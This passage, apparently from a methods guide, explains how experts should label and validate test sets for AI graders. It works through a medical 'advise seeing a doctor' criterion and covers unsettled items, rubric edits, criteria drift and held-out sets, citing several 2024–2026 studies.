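Cases need relabelling because their old labels may follow different instructions. In the essay comparison, the human raters had used the benchmark's own guidelines, while the graders received criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. That difference could explain part of the gap between the raters and the graders. Experts who think the new criterion is a mistake should still apply it and record their objection separately. The clinician who wants to accept a nurse's assessment should label that case "not met" and propose a change to the criterion.

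The experts should label blind, as with the changed verdicts. The three people who checked an AI grader's scores in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) labeled blind, but the reviewer in the citation study examined the models' decisions before confirming or correcting them. That reviewer confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions, and it is hard to know how many a blind reviewer would have changed.

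The words that decide a verdict show what a disagreement is about. Pan and colleagues examined human comparisons in which each evaluator rated two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then chose an overall winner. The researchers then applied a fixed rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one quality and worse on none. When they applied the rule to an evaluator's own ratings, the result contradicted that evaluator's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average ratings of the other three evaluators, the result contradicted the choice in 28.8%. So people can disagree because they see the responses differently, even if they would follow the same rule.

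If two experts quote the same words from the criterion and interpret them differently, the criterion needs revising. If they quote different words from the conversation, one of them may have overlooked something, and changing the criterion won't help. An expert who can't quote any words from the criterion is probably applying an unwritten rule. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) recommends a similar practice for AI graders, in which each judgment cites text that a reader can check.

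The experts' notes on three disputed users might look like this. In each case, the response doesn't advise seeing a doctor.

| What the user says | Words of the criterion in question | Label | What the author has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse diagnosed eczema on Monday | "a doctor" | Not met | Whether to include nurses |
| A doctor diagnosed eczema two years ago, and it has come back | "the problem" | The text does not settle this | Whether a new flare-up needs a new assessment |
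| The cream prescribed on Monday hasn't helped yet | "the user says" | The text does not settle this | Whether an implied assessment is enough |

The author should ask clinicians how risky it is to accept a nurse's assessment or a diagnosis that is two years old. But one named person should make the decision and write it into the criterion, because otherwise the test set will contain a rule that the grader was not given.

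Suppose the author changes the exception to "if the user says a doctor or nurse has already assessed the current episode of the problem". This second edit changes the correct verdict for the user who saw a nurse from "not met" to "met". The verdict for the user with the two-year-old diagnosis is now "not met". The third user's case still has no correct verdict, because the author hasn't decided whether an implied assessment counts. The experts then have to relabel every item that the new words might affect.

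Items that remain unsettled should stay in the set but not count as right or wrong. If a grader judges 45 of 50 settled items correctly, its accuracy is 90%. Adding 10 unsettled items with arbitrary labels would lower that to about 83% on average, and improving the grader could not reliably remove the extra errors. The tester should report the number of unsettled items separately, because leaving them out of the score makes the test easier. It is also useful to record the grader's verdicts on these items, which show how it will read the criterion in practice.

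### Helping the grader apply the chosen reading

Once the author has chosen a reading, examples can help a grader apply it. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to the rubrics that two older AI graders used for essays and for responses to instructions. People had already scored the work using the original rubrics, so the study measured whether an edit brought the graders closer to those scores. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

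Adding context and three essays with human scores improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 combinations of essay question and quality. For word choice on one question, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama 3.1 had two significant improvements and three significant declines. Judging each requirement in a separate request helped more consistently. On the instruction-following task, it raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. When the graders answered all the questions in one request, they strongly favored "yes".

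Huynh and colleagues added essays that people had scored, whereas the examples in Han and Kim's rewritten clauses came from verdicts on which the graders already agreed. This may be one reason only the first study found better agreement with people, though the studies differ in many other ways. An author who adds an example about a nurse to the doctor exception should use one that experts have labelled.

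### Criteria drift and the held-out set

People often discover what they want from a criterion only when they apply it to real cases. Researchers working on EvalGen, a tool that helps people build AI graders, called this criteria drift in 2024. An expert may therefore label the first items under a different reading of the criterion than the last ones. Having the expert relabel the first few items at the end of a session can reveal such a change.

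Drift can improve a criterion. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observed 19 workshops in which mental health experts wrote rules for language models, and found that the experts wanted to test their drafts on realistic conversations as they wrote. The researchers then built an editor that allows this and tried it with 22 experts in mental health and law. The resulting policies contained more new ideas than those written with a simpler tool, including more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert. However, this doesn't prove that a grader can apply the rules.

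If the author keeps rewriting the criterion until the grader passes the test set, the final wording may have passed only by luck. Suppose 10 wordings are equally good, and the grader judges 80% of cases correctly with each. If its errors under different wordings are independent, the best of the 10 will score about 93% on a set of 20 items, but still 80% on new cases. Adding a clause for each failed item causes a similar problem and makes the criterion longer. Huynh and colleagues found that graders tended to agree less with people when rubrics were more complex.

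The remedy is a held-out set, a group of items that the author doesn't see while revising the criterion. Han and Kim used 20% of their articles and conversations to choose and rewrite clauses and the other 80% to measure the result. No source text appeared in both parts, and they extracted the human labels for the second part only after finalizing every version of the rubric.

For the doctor exception, the tester should hold out whole situations instead of random items. If the author has seen 10 cases about nurses, an eleventh with different wording tests very little. Cases about pharmacists, video consultations or a doctor who assessed a family member's similar rash would be better to hold out. If a case becomes an example in the criterion, the tester should remove it from the test set, as Huynh and colleagues did with their example essays.

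Experts should label the held-out items under the final wording, without discussing them with the author. If they mark as large a share unsettled as in the first set, the revision has resolved the cases the author saw but not the underlying ambiguity. If the author uses the held-out results to revise the criterion again, those items become part of the development set, and the next test needs new ones.
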